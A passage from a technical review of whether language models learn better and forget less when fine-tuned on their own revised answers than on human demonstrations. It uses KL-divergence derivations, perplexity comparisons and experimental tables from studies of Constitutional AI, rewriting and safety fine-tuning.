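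Suppose a model responds to a harmful request by complying with probability 0.7, explaining why it won't help with probability 0.2, referring the user to a support service with probability 0.099, and giving a particular stock refusal with probability 0.001. Dropping the compliant answers and rescaling the rest gives about 0.667, 0.330 and 0.003. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this kind of filtering yields the smallest D(new‖old) of any distribution that contains only acceptable answers, which here is log(1/0.3), or 1.20. If contractors answer every such request with the stock refusal, a model that matches them is just as safe, but its D(new‖old) is log(1/0.001), or 6.91.

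On this account, a fixed dataset from any author could work very well if its answers followed the nearest acceptable distribution. Shenfeld and colleagues confirmed this in a toy problem simple enough for them to calculate that distribution. Nobody can calculate it for open-ended replies to harmful requests. A revision also differs from a filtered sample, because the generator's extra context may lead to an answer it would be quite unlikely to give from the request alone.

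Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, place more weight on when the model writes the answers, since even its own answers become off-policy as training proceeds. They found that answers sampled once from the initial model did not prevent forgetting, and recommend sampling new ones at least at the start of each epoch. By this standard, the original Constitutional AI revisions were off-policy from the start.

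Chen and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning forgets less because a language model has many kinds of behaviour, and reinforcement learning can shift one of them towards the new task and leave the others in place. Supervised fine-tuning has to cover all of the new data, and may take probability away from old behaviour to do so. In a model with only one kind of behaviour, they argue, reinforcement learning does abandon old behaviour faster, as one might expect from its ability to settle on a few good responses. They also report that distance from the initial model did not always predict forgetting in their experiments, contrary to what Shenfeld and colleagues propose.

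Sharma and colleagues think the quality of the answers is what matters. They studied models that first imitate answers written by another model, the teacher, and then go through reinforcement learning based on a stronger model's preferences. They attribute nearly all the gains from the second step to the teacher's weakness, because imitating the stronger model directly worked about as well or better. They suggest this is because learning from preferences can only strengthen answers a model already gives, and a weak model may give no good ones. They used other models to judge how well the trained models followed general instructions, and they warn against applying their conclusion to human feedback.

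Closeness and quality can conflict, because a strong teacher's answer may be better than anything the student would write and therefore unlike the student's own output. Chen and colleagues recommend training on the student's current samples, which Sharma and colleagues expect to be too poor when the student is weak. If Ren and colleagues are right that one model's writing is close to what another would write, the conflict may be mild for answers from a strong model, but it would remain for human-written answers.

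### Where the views are compatible

Writing a training answer involves deciding what it should contain, putting it into words and checking the result. Most of the proposals divide these jobs between the model and someone or something else.

| Proposal | Source of the content | Source of the wording | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Generator, guided by human-written principles | Generator | The generator's own critique |
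| Yang and colleagues | Reference answer | Trained model | Simple rules, such as comparing final answers in arithmetic |
| Ren and colleagues, "minimal change" method | Trained model's draft, with corrections | Mostly the trained model | GPT-4 |
| Zhang, proposed clean-up | Small model, guided by principles | Small model | A more advanced model |
| Zhou and colleagues | People | People | The researchers' selection and editing |
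| Chen and colleagues, repeated sampling | Trained model in its current state | Trained model in its current state | A program that marks answers right or wrong |

The view of Bai and colleagues is at one end of this range, but in the long term they aimed to make human supervision as effective as possible, not to remove it.

The "minimal change" method of Ren and colleagues is the clearest compromise. The model under training drafts an answer, and GPT-4 changes only what is needed to fix the errors. This keeps most of the model's wording and adds knowledge the model may lack. But Ren and colleagues report that GPT-4 often failed to correct the draft fully, and that the method needs a corrector that understands the whole solution.

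Repeated sampling also relies on outside help, because a program has to discard the wrong answers. This is easy in arithmetic, but a harmful request has no single right answer to compare with, so a person or another model would have to judge whether a reply was acceptable. If the model judged its own replies, the problem of blind spots would return. A developer could combine the proposals by having the current model draft new answers in each epoch and a stronger model correct them, but would have to generate and check the data again every time.

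### Five questions that divide them

1. **Are revisions closer than human demonstrations to what the trained model would already say?** The case for self-written answers assumes that they are, but the mismatch between the generator and the trained model in the original method makes this uncertain.
2. **Does closeness prevent forgetting?** Yang and colleagues and Shenfeld and colleagues expect a smaller shift to do less damage. Chen and colleagues doubt that distance from the initial model is always a reliable guide.
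3. **Is a fixed dataset enough?** Constitutional AI's supervised stage uses one. Shenfeld and colleagues think a well-chosen fixed dataset could work, while Chen and colleagues found that a model's answers need refreshing as it changes.
4. **Which flaws does a model inherit from revised answers?** If critiques miss the generator's characteristic errors, those errors enter the training data, and familiar wording gives no protection against them.
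5. **What can self-revision teach?** A model may be able to teach itself a better manner of answering if pretraining has already supplied the necessary knowledge. Facts and skills that it lacks would have to come from somewhere else.

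## Are revised responses closer to what the model already says?

Revised answers are probably closer in wording to the trained model's own output than human demonstrations are. But revised answers are no closer in whether they decline a request, which is the behaviour the researchers want to change. Bai and colleagues measured neither kind of closeness, so the evidence is a short derivation and some experiments on other kinds of text, mostly answers to maths problems.

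### How likely is a given revision?

A revision comes out of four random steps. The generator $G$ writes a draft $y_0$, the program draws a principle $c$, and the generator writes a critique $k$ and then a revision $y$. As before, $e$ stands for the worked examples, and each principle supplies a critique request $q_c$ and a revision request $r_c$. If all 16 principles are equally likely, the probability that the first round ends in the revision $y$, given the request $x$, is a sum over every path that leads to it:

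$$R(y \mid x) = \sum_{y_0}\sum_{c}\sum_{k} G(y_0 \mid x)\cdot\tfrac{1}{16}\cdot G(k \mid e,x,y_0,q_c)\cdot G(y \mid e,x,y_0,q_c,k,r_c)$$

Let $M$ be the model that is about to learn from these revisions. Its expected loss on one of them, summed over the tokens, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim R}\left[-\log M(y \mid x)\right] = H(R) + D(R \,\|\, M)$$

where $H(R)$ is the entropy of the revisions, which training cannot change. The extra loss at the start of training is therefore $D(R\|M)$, the KL divergence with the revisions first. The same formula holds for human demonstrations, with their distribution in place of $R$, and the question is which of the two divergences is smaller.

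The formula does not guarantee that revised responses are closer to what $M$ already says. $M$ is conditioned only on the request, while the generator also had the draft, the critique and the principle. Critique and revision are used because the generator would rarely give the revised answer from the request alone. If a sentence becomes likely only once the critique is in the context, $M$ may give it as low a probability as anything a contractor would write.

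### The smallest possible distance

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, work out how close a harmless training set can get. Suppose $M$ already answers a certain request harmlessly with probability $P$. Deleting its harmful answers and rescaling the rest gives a new distribution, $M^+(y) = M(y)/P$. For any distribution $Q$ that contains only harmless answers,

$$D(Q \,\|\, M) = \sum_y Q(y)\log\frac{Q(y)}{P\,M^+(y)} = -\log P + D(Q \,\|\, M^+)$$

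The last term is zero when $Q$ equals $M^+$ and positive otherwise, so the nearest harmless distribution is the model's own, restricted to harmless answers. Shenfeld and colleagues proved the same about filtering. With $P = 0.05$, the restricted distribution's distance from the model is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. This distance is the same whether the answers are one line or three pages long.

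The first term is the same whether a contractor, a stronger model or the model itself writes the harmless answers. Only the second term differs, and it measures how far the writer's mix of harmless answers is from the mix the model would give. Revisions that stay harmful reduce the total divergence, so a dataset can be closer to the model because it is worse. If a tenth of the revisions still helped with the harmful request, the part of the divergence that comes from the choice between helping and declining would fall from 3.0 to about 2.4 nats.

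Sampling from $M^+$ is slow when $P$ is small. At 0.05, a program has to draw about 20 answers to keep one. Lee and colleagues therefore added an instruction to the prompt, telling the model that the request was harmful and that it should refuse, and used a separate safety classifier to discard the failures. The instruction produces more usable answers, but it can change the proportions of different kinds of answer. Suppose the model's 5% of harmless answers consists of 4% explanations and 1% referrals to a support service (invented figures), so that $M^+$ is 80% explanations. If the instructed model gives each kind half the time, the second term is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2), or 0.22 nats. Lee and colleagues prove that their self-written data are closer to the model than a teacher's only when this distortion is smaller than the teacher's excess over harmful and ordinary requests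 together.

Critiques and principles could distort the model's usual mix of responses more than one general instruction does. For instance, the principle about young children favours answers that suit a child, which a model would seldom write if it saw only an adult's question.

*ThinkSafe* also measured the perplexity of several safety datasets under the model before training. For Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, the self-written answers had a perplexity of 1.55, compared with 7.35 for STAR-1, a dataset whose reasoning came from a larger model. Both kinds of text are machine-written, and the paper has no human-written answers to compare. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) makes the same case for self-written safety answers more cautiously, saying that answers from outside "may" shift a model away from its native responses.

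Training on responses close to the model's own also did not help when they mostly showed behaviour it already had. As a control, Lee and colleagues left out the instruction, sampled five answers to each request and kept the request only if all five were safe. If each answer had a 5% chance of being safe ($P = 0.05$), all five would be safe about three times in ten million, so the surviving requests were mostly ones the model already handled well. On Qwen3-8B, the average of the harmful-response and needless-refusal rates was 19.6% before training, 21.3% after training on the control data and 4.5% after training on the instructed answers.

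### One refusal in two wordings

Two refusals can differ in perplexity because of their wording, even when the model finds the decision to refuse equally unlikely in both. Suppose a model that nearly always complies is trained on a 40-token refusal. The first three tokens commit the answer to declining, and each has a loss of 5 nats (the negative natural logarithm of its probability) whoever wrote it. The other 37 tokens each have a loss of 0.7 nats if the refusal is in the model's own wording, or 2.0 nats if it is in a person's.

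| Wording | First 3 tokens | Other 37 tokens | Total | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's | 15 nats | 25.9 nats | 40.9 nats | about 2.8 |
| A person's | 15 nats | 74 nats | 89 nats | about 9.3 |

The model would begin this way about three times in ten million, whichever version it is learning, so all 48.1 nats of the difference come from the wording. A low perplexity for the whole refusal mainly means that the model would continue that way once it had begun to decline, and is weak evidence of whether it would begin to decline at all.

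The 48.1-nat difference is all additional KL divergence unless people's refusals are more varied than the model's, in which case some of it is entropy.

Familiar wording still has a practical benefit, because training adjusts the model most on the tokens it finds least likely. In this example, the three tokens that express the decision get about 14% of the total adjustment in the model's wording and 8.5% in the person's. The rest teaches a way of writing.

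### Human and machine-written answers compared

Ren and colleagues made the most direct comparison in 2024, using two chat models that are now several generations old, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-13B-chat. They took questions from five datasets that include reasoning or code written by people: GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition problems, of which they used the algebra), ECQA (multiple-choice common-sense questions), and HumanEval and MBPP (short programming tasks). They had GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer the same questions, then trained a separate copy of each chat model on each set of answers. They used 1,000 examples for maths and common sense, and fewer for code.

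| Questions | Trained model | Perplexity, human answers | Perplexity, GPT-4 answers | Accuracy after human answers | Accuracy after GPT-4 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Mistral | 4.54 | 2.35 | 43.4% | 59.7% |
| GSM8K | Llama | 3.27 | 2.30 | 36.4% | 42.8% |
| MATH algebra | Mistral | 5.83 | 2.20 | 20.6% | 30.2% |
| MATH algebra | Llama | 5.15 | 2.59 | 12.6% | 15.0% |
| ECQA | Mistral | 51.3 | 6.35 | 68.0% | 72.2% |
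| ECQA | Llama | 11.96 | 5.33 | 63.1% | 65.6% |
| HumanEval | Mistral | 5.69 | 4.71 | 32.3% | 36.6% |
| HumanEval | Llama | 5.75 | 4.33 | 14.6% | 15.9% |
| MBPP | Mistral | 7.78 | 3.42 | 27.6% | 35.4% |
| MBPP | Llama | 4.74 | 3.33 | 20.0% | 20.2% |

GPT-4's answers had lower perplexity than the human ones and led to higher accuracy in all ten cases. Claude's answers led to higher accuracy than the human ones in nine. The exception was Llama on HumanEval, where the difference was about one problem out of 164. Training on the human answers raised Mistral's maths scores by only about two points each, from 41.3% on GSM8K and 18.5% on algebra.

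But GPT-4's answers differ from the human-written ones in more than familiarity. GPT-4 may explain maths better, and its answers are longer, which many researchers had thought was why such data work. Ren and colleagues ran several more experiments to separate these explanations.

### Familiarity or detail?

In the first experiment, GPT-4 expanded the human solutions step by step while keeping as much of the original wording as it could. The results were far longer than GPT-4's direct answers, at 315 tokens compared with 180 on GSM8K and 484 compared with 329 on algebra. Mistral learned less from them, scoring 50.6% on GSM8K and 22.3% on algebra, so added detail does not explain the advantage of GPT-4's answers. Perplexity does not fully explain this result either. When GPT-4 wrote its own step-by-step algebra solutions, their perplexity was 2.25, almost the same as the 2.20 of its direct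 answers, yet Mistral's accuracy was 23.9% after training on them, compared with 30.2% for the direct answers.

In the second experiment, the researchers tried to hold the content fixed by having GPT-4 or Claude answer each question and then paraphrase its own answer. They put the version with lower perplexity into one training set and the other version into a second. Training on the low-perplexity set led to higher accuracy in all 12 comparisons, which covered two answer-writing models, two trained models and three kinds of question. Mistral trained on GPT-4's text scored 60.0% on GSM8K with the low-perplexity set and 54.7% with the other, and 30.3% and 23.1% on algebra. On ECQA the differences were mostly small.

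This is the best evidence in the paper that familiar wording helps by itself, although a paraphrase of a mathematical argument may also be a slightly worse argument. Familiarity also seems to account for only part of the gap between human-written and machine-written answers. The high-perplexity GPT-4 set on GSM8K had a higher perplexity than the human answers (5.58 versus 4.54), yet Mistral scored 11 points higher after training on it than after training on the human answers.

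The third experiment did without a stronger model. Mistral rewrote the human solutions in its own style, with two of its own correct answers in the prompt as examples. The researchers kept only the rewrites that still reached the right final answer, which were 73.7% on GSM8K, 91.2% on ECQA and 24% on algebra. Accuracy rose from 43.4% to 51.0% on GSM8K and from 68.0% to 69.0% on ECQA. It fell by a point on algebra, where most of the training data had gone, but training on the human answers to the same 240 or so questions gave 17.4%, compared with 19.6% for the rewrites. Llama-2 couldn't follow the examples well enough to take part. (Yang and colleagues used much the same kind of rewriting to reduce forgetting.)

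Ren and colleagues also trained Mistral only on its own correct answers, the text most familiar to it. This worked better than training on human answers for both sets of maths problems. On ECQA, however, the model scored 58.6%, more than nine points lower than with human answers, and the researchers found many correct choices with unsound reasoning in the training data. ECQA questions are multiple-choice, so it is easy to get them right for a bad reason. Similarly, a revision can correctly decline a harmful request but explain the refusal poorly.

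### "Self-written" or merely "machine-written"?

The "minimal change" method is the closest thing in the paper to critique and revision. Ren and colleagues also tried it across models, training Mistral on Llama's drafts as corrected by GPT-4, and Llama on Mistral's corrected drafts. This in effect tests what happens when the model that writes the drafts is not the one being trained.

| Training answers for Mistral | Average perplexity | GSM8K | MATH algebra | ECQA | MBPP | HumanEval |
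|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's drafts, corrected | 2.47 | 56.2% | 31.4% | 69.9% | 35.4% | 40.9% |
| Llama's drafts, corrected | 3.51 | 54.7% | 29.7% | 70.9% | 36.4% | 42.7% |
| GPT-4's own answers | 3.81 | 59.7% | 30.2% | 72.2% | 35.4% | 36.5% |

Mistral's own text was the most familiar to it, but the accuracies are close, and Mistral did better with Llama's drafts than with its own on three of the five collections. Llama did slightly better with its own drafts on four of the five. This evidence suggests that which model wrote the answers matters much less than whether a model wrote them. That would support the original Constitutional AI procedure, which used one model's text to train another. It also weakens the case for requiring self-revision.

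Machine-written text is not always familiar to a model, however. When GPT-4 reworded the human GSM8K solutions without changing their logic, Mistral's perplexity was 4.77, slightly higher than on the originals. On Claude's rewordings, it was 2.90. GPT-4's step-by-step expansions of the same solutions kept much of the human wording, but their perplexity was only 2.59, close to the 2.35 of GPT-4's direct answers. Familiarity therefore seems to depend on which model rewrites the text and on the instructions it is given, and the same may be true of revisions.

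Maths problems also differ from harmful requests in how far the desired responses must be from what the model already says, whoever writes them. If a model solves a problem 41% of the time, the distance to a set of correct answers is at least −ln 0.41, or 0.9 nats. If it declines a request once in a thousand times, the distance to a set of refusals is at least 6.9 nats. Ren and colleagues mainly compared wording and reasoning on tasks that the models were already willing to attempt, so their results apply to the last 37 tokens of the invented refusal and hardly at all to the first three.

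### Choosing answers by their probability

If familiar answers are better training material, a developer can collect several answers to each question and keep the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. Zhang, Dai and Peng tested this in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025), using pretrained models, the kind that Bai and colleagues fine-tuned. They gathered answers to about 80,800 maths, logic and code questions from six sources, checked them for correctness and selected the most probable ones. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 41.5% across the tests when trained on this selection, compared with 38.8% when trained only on answers from the strongest source, the much larger Llama-3.1-405B. The figures for Qwen2.5-7B were 56.7% and 42.9%.

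A second experiment used 350,400 instructions for which public datasets already contained at least two answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, training on the most probable answers gave an average score of 35.9, compared with 32.8 for random answers and 30.8 for the least probable. (The paper's table labels the least probable set "Highest", apparently by mistake.) The order was the same for Mistral and Qwen. This is a more convincing test of closeness than a comparison between two authors, because all three sets answer the same questions and draw on the same pool of answers.

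Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained model, had it write solutions, and trained a fresh copy of the same pretrained model on them. But Llama-3.1-8B averaged only 29.4% after this training, compared with 36.8% after training on the original dataset, even though the solutions should be close to the copy's own distribution. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower score to a loss of variety, and errors in the solutions may have contributed. Constitutional AI also trains a pretrained model on answers written by a fine-tuned descendant of that model.

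Ren, Chen and Liu (2025) argue in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* that perplexity is a poor measure of how familiar a response is to a model. It scores one exact sequence of words, although the model might express the same thing in many other ways. It is also lower for predictable styles. On ECQA, Mistral's perplexity was 4.94 on deliberately redundant answers and 5.55 on GPT-4o's plain answers, although Mistral was very unlikely to write in the redundant style itself. Each repetition is easy to predict from the text before it, even if the model would not have started repeating itself.

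Their remedy is to put one of the model's own answers, to a different question, into the prompt as an example of style, and then measure the candidate's perplexity. They used 50 sample questions to choose among several ways of generating answers, such as asking GPT-4o directly or asking for numbered steps. The chosen methods averaged 64.19% accuracy, compared with 62.97% for the average method and about 63.5% for the best single one. The gain is small overall but larger on tasks where extra training data helped a lot. For refusals, the warning about style matters more than the remedy, because stock phrases and repeated disclaimers tend to get a low perplexity even when the model would not say them.

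### Length and temperature

Perplexity averages over tokens, so it depends on an answer's length. If the invented refusal continued for another 40 tokens at 0.7 nats each, its total surprisal would rise from 40.9 to 68.9 nats, but its perplexity would fall from 2.8 to 2.4 because the improbable opening would count for less in the average.

This affects the human comparison because GPT-4's answers were longer. Multiplying the average length by the logarithm of the average perplexity gives a rough estimate of a whole answer's negative log-probability. For Mistral, this is about 195 nats for a human answer and 154 for a GPT-4 answer on GSM8K, and 288 and 259 on algebra. On ECQA the order reverses, with 290 nats for the human explanation and 326 for GPT-4's, which was more than twice as long. The estimate is crude, since a few very unusual answers can inflate an average perplexity. Still, these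 results measure familiarity per token, while the KL divergence between two distributions of answers concerns whole answers.

The totals also aren't KL divergences, because they include entropy. Ren and colleagues attribute the high perplexity of the human ECQA answers partly to the greater variety of styles in which people write about common sense. This variety raises the entropy of the human text, so it would raise perplexity even for a model that had learned the human distribution perfectly.

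Lowering the sampling temperature can reduce perplexity while increasing divergence from the model. Suppose again that three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Text sampled at temperature 1 has an expected loss of 0.90 nats per token, a perplexity of 2.5 and zero divergence from the model. At temperature 0.5, the expected loss falls to 0.69 and the perplexity to 2.0, but the divergence rises to 0.09 because the samples favour the most likely token more than the model does. Bai and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, which avoids this distortion but may have given their revisions a higher perplexity than answers that another laboratory samples at a lower temperature. A fair comparison with human demonstrations would have to match lengths, state the temperature and report the loss on the opening words separately.

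### When the generator is not the trained model

In the original procedure, the generator $G$ was a helpful-only model and the trained model $M$ a pretrained one. The divergence then splits into two parts:

$$D(R \,\|\, M) = D(R \,\|\, G) + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim R}\left[\log\frac{G(y \mid x)}{M(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The first part is how far the revisions are from what the generator would have produced from the request alone. The second corrects for the difference between the generator and the model being trained, and can be positive or negative. It is zero if they are the same model, as when Kutasov and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to generate the answers and then trained it on them.

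The mismatch may have helped Bai and colleagues with the decision to decline. If the helpful-only model declines a request once in a thousand times and the pretrained model once in twenty (invented figures), the negative log-probability of declining is 6.9 nats under the helpful-only model and 3.0 under the pretrained model. The mismatch probably hurt with the wording, because the revisions are in the manner of a trained assistant, which the pretrained model has not learned.

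*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compares how pretrained models and their instruction-tuned versions choose a number from 1 to 30. In all 15 pairs, the tuned model's choices were less evenly spread. The pretrained OLMo-2-7B gave no number a probability above 0.045, while its tuned version gave a single number 0.9996. That number therefore has a surprisal of at least 3.1 nats under the pretrained model, as much as the whole decision to decline in the example with $P = 0.05$. In another pair, the pretrained model's most likely choice was 17, while the tuned model almost always chose 15. Tuned models may concentrate on particular stock phrases in a similar way, but picking a number is very different from writing a refusal, and the two versions did not receive identical prompts.

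Human text may also be closer to what a pretrained model would write than to what a chat model would write, because pretraining consists largely of learning to predict what people wrote. Ren and colleagues measured perplexity only with chat models, which had already been trained to write like assistants, so the gap they found between human and machine-written answers may be larger than it would be for the model that Bai and colleagues trained. Zhang and colleagues used pretrained models, but they sorted answers by probability, not by whether a person had written them.

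*ThinkSafe* reports a less encouraging result than the exchange of drafts between Mistral and Llama. Lee and colleagues had two reasoning models of similar size, Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, write safety answers for each other. DeepSeek's model became safer, but Qwen3's average score on reasoning tests fell by 22.6 percentage points. These answers include long passages of reasoning, where two models can differ more than in a short solution to a word problem. A helpful-only model and the pretrained model it came from are much more alike than these two, so the damage in Constitutional AI was probably smaller. *ThinkSafe* also relies on the model it trains already having some safety training to draw on, and cautions that a pretrained model may have none.

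### Four rounds of revision

Each round uses only the request and the latest revision, so the revisions form a Markov chain, a sequence in which each step depends only on the one before. Over successive rounds, the influence of the first draft tends to fade, and the answers depend increasingly on how the generator rewrites text.

Small habits can build up this way. Suppose each round has a 10% chance of adding a sentence of sympathy to an answer that lacks one, and no round removes it, while the trained model would include such a sentence 1% of the time (again invented figures). After one round, 10% of the revisions contain the sentence, which contributes about 0.14 nats to the divergence from the model. After four rounds, 34% contain it, and the contribution rises to about 0.95 nats. Later rounds could also have the opposite effect, by copying most of the earlier text, as in the grocery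 example, or by replacing an awkward sentence with a more ordinary one.

Training on the revisions from all four rounds reduces any drift. The KL divergence of an equal mixture of the four rounds from the model is at most the average of their separate divergences, so the early revisions partly offset the late ones. Bai and colleagues could have checked for drift by computing the pretrained model's loss on each round's revisions for the same prompts. They scored each round for harmlessness and helpfulness but did not report these losses.

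## Does a smaller shift mean less forgetting?

A short derivation shows why familiar text tends to change a model less than unfamiliar text does. Only experiments can show whether a smaller change also means less forgetting. Most suggest that it does, but nearly all of them concern maths, code or general instructions. Some also show that developers can prevent forgetting in ways that don't depend on who wrote the answers.

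### How familiar tokens affect training

At each position in a response, the model computes a score $z_j$ for every token $j$ in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

If the target token is $y$, the loss at that position is $-\log p_y$, or $-z_y + \log\sum_k e^{z_k}$. Its derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y} = -(1-p_y), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = p_j \quad (j \neq y)$$

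Training moves the scores in the opposite direction to these derivatives. The target's score therefore rises in proportion to $1-p_y$, which is the rule behind the "trespass" example, and the other scores fall by the same total amount. The change in the model's weights is a sum of these score changes, each multiplied by how strongly that score depends on the weights.

The push on the target's score can't exceed 1, so a token with a probability of 0.0001 gets hardly more push (0.9999) than one with a probability of 0.01 (0.99). The size of a training step also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Most of the experiments below used AdamW, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so halving every gradient would leave the steps about the same size. Under AdamW, the factor $1-p$ mainly determines which tokens set the direction of the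 step.

### What a model can learn from its own text

Suppose a model $M$ trains on its own unaltered samples. The average gradient is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim M}\left[\nabla\log M(y \mid x)\right] = \sum_y M(y \mid x)\,\frac{\nabla M(y \mid x)}{M(y \mid x)} = \nabla\sum_y M(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so their sum has no gradient. If the training answers come from a distribution of revisions $R$ instead, subtracting this zero from the average gradient gives

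$$\sum_y R(y \mid x)\,\nabla\log M(y \mid x) = \sum_y \left[R(y \mid x) - M(y \mid x)\right]\nabla\log M(y \mid x)$$

On average, only the difference between the revisions and the model's own answers affects training. Suppose the model complies with the wifi request 90% of the time, explains an objection 8% of the time and gives a stock refusal 2% of the time, while the shares in the revisions are 5%, 90% and 5% (invented figures). Training then pushes compliance down and the other two up, each in proportion to its gap, which is 85 percentage points for compliance, 82 for explanations and 3 for stock refusals. If the explanations in the revisions have the same wording as the model's own, the data doesn't push the model to explain its objections differently.

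This is the best theoretical argument for self-revision, but the equation describes only the first training step and assumes sampling at temperature 1. The difference between $R$ and $M$ also includes any mismatch between the generator and the trained model, and everything else that the revision prompt changed, such as a tone suited to young children.

### Rewriting human answers

Yang and colleagues tested whether closer answers reduce forgetting, using Llama-2-7b-chat, a small chat model that Meta released in 2023. For each example, they gave the model the task description $c$, the request $x$ and the dataset's answer $y$, with the instruction "Using the reference answer as a guide, write your own response." The model then sampled its own version:

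$$\tilde{y} \sim M(\cdot \mid c, x, y)$$

For maths problems, the prompt was slightly different, and a program compared the final answers. If the answers differed, the researchers kept the original. They trained the model to give $\tilde{y}$ from $c$ and $x$ alone.

Two of the datasets Yang and colleagues used, Dolly and LIMA, are close to human demonstrations. Employees of the software company Databricks wrote Dolly, and LIMA is a set of 1,000 examples from Zhou and colleagues. Two others came mainly from OpenAI's models, Alpaca from text-davinci-003 and OpenHermes from GPT-4. Yang and colleagues used all of LIMA, 2,000 examples each from Dolly and Alpaca, and 20,000 from OpenHermes.

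They then sent each trained model harmful instructions, first in plain form and then with a jailbreak suffix, which is text designed to make a model comply. To measure helpfulness, they had GPT-4 compare each model's answers to 805 ordinary instructions with those of text-davinci-003.

| Training answers | Safe, plain requests | Safe, with jailbreak | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 99.8% | 88.9% | 66.0% |
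| Dolly, original | 81.7% | 26.5% | 22.1% |
| Dolly, rewritten | 97.3% | 72.7% | 57.5% |
| LIMA, original | 81.4% | 58.1% | 41.3% |
| LIMA, rewritten | 94.4% | 78.1% | 59.4% |
| Alpaca, original | 86.5% | 52.7% | 27.6% |
| Alpaca, rewritten | 96.2% | 86.2% | 65.1% |
| OpenHermes, original | 91.5% | 61.5% | 65.3% |
| OpenHermes, rewritten | 96.0% | 87.5% | 72.9% |

(The paper's main table pairs the 72.7% for Dolly with a win rate of 61.6%, but the higher win rate comes from a slightly different rewriting prompt, which scored 69.6% with the jailbreak.)

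On Dolly, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the model's safety score under the jailbreak by 62 percentage points, while fine-tuning on the rewritten answers lowered it by 16. The original Alpaca and OpenHermes answers also reduced safety substantially, although language models had written them. The score after Alpaca was even lower than after LIMA. The datasets contain different requests, so this is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that machine-written text protects a model's safety behaviour only if it is close to what that model would write. For learning new tasks, Ren and colleagues had found that it made little difference which model wrote the answers.

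Some of the apparent forgetting may be a change in style. Dolly and Alpaca answers can be very short. When asked to name three types of machine learning, Alpaca's original answer is one sentence, while the rewritten version gives each type its own paragraph. A model that learns to be brief may lose to text-davinci-003 even if it is as capable as before. The safety test has a similar weakness. It identifies refusals by keywords, so a model that learned to refuse in other words might fail it.

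The losses on untrained tasks are harder to explain this way. After training on OpenFunctions, a dataset about calling software functions, the model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 29.4% to 21.5%, and its score on the HumanEval programming problems fell from 13.4% to 9.8%. When it trained on rewritten answers instead, the scores were 29.1% and 15.2%. Rewriting didn't always help this much. Training on MagiCoder, a programming dataset, reduced the model's score on function calls from 19.6% to 3.6%, and rewriting the answers only raised this to 8.0%. After training on Dolly, the model was better at programming with the original answers (17.1%) than with the rewritten ones (14.6%).

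Yang and colleagues also varied the proportion of rewritten answers in the training set. As that proportion rose, the model's weights changed less, its replies to harmful instructions stayed closer to its earlier ones, and its scores improved. The similarity measure adds less evidence than it seems to, because the earlier replies were nearly all refusals, so a model that keeps refusing will score well on both similarity and safety.

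The researchers in all these experiments wanted to keep a model's existing safety behaviour, whereas Constitutional AI teaches safety as a new behaviour. Its developers therefore have to worry about the model forgetting everything else it has learned.

### Later work on rewriting

Llama-2-7b-chat is small and old, but the same paper also reports results for two other models. Llama-2-13b-chat was safe under the jailbreak 98.9% of the time before training on GSM8K, 88.3% after training on the original answers, and 94.4% after training on rewritten ones. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained on OpenFunctions, the corresponding figures were 94.8%, 79.8% and 96.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning did less damage here than in the worst cases above, so rewriting the answers had less room to help.

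*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applies the idea to safety data. The "safety tax" is the reasoning ability a model can lose through safety training. The researchers fine-tuned s1.1-7B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, on refusals from an existing dataset. As they added more unmodified refusals, the model's solutions to competition maths problems moved further from its earlier solutions and were less often correct. Both effects were weaker when a larger share of the refusals had been rewritten. This experiment is closer to Constitutional AI than anything in the 2024 paper, because the model is learning to refuse and the ability it might lose is reasoning.

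Demonstrations can also be used without training on their text. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) describes follow-up work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which a teacher model with a demonstration in its prompt supervises answers that the student model generates. The student learned new skills with less forgetting. A person can therefore provide the content of an answer while the model provides all the wording.

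### Measuring the shift

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a measurement that predicts how much a model has forgotten, whatever the training method. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on maths, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and trained a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can. For each task they trained many copies with different settings, some by supervised fine-tuning and others by reinforcement learning. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, instruction following and programming, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

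The models trained by reinforcement learning kept their earlier abilities almost intact as they improved on the new tasks. The models trained by supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores but forgot much more, especially when the new task was maths, where even small gains came with a sharp decline elsewhere. Models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off on the chemistry questions. However, the supervised answers for maths and chemistry came from DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o, not from people, so these results compare a model's own text with another model's text.

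To find the cause of the difference, the researchers built a toy task that they could repeat hundreds of times. A small network saw a handwritten digit and had to name any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for a picture of a 4. The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and the researchers measured forgetting by its later performance on that task. One supervised dataset labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another labelled even digits 0 or 4 and odd digits 1 or 5.

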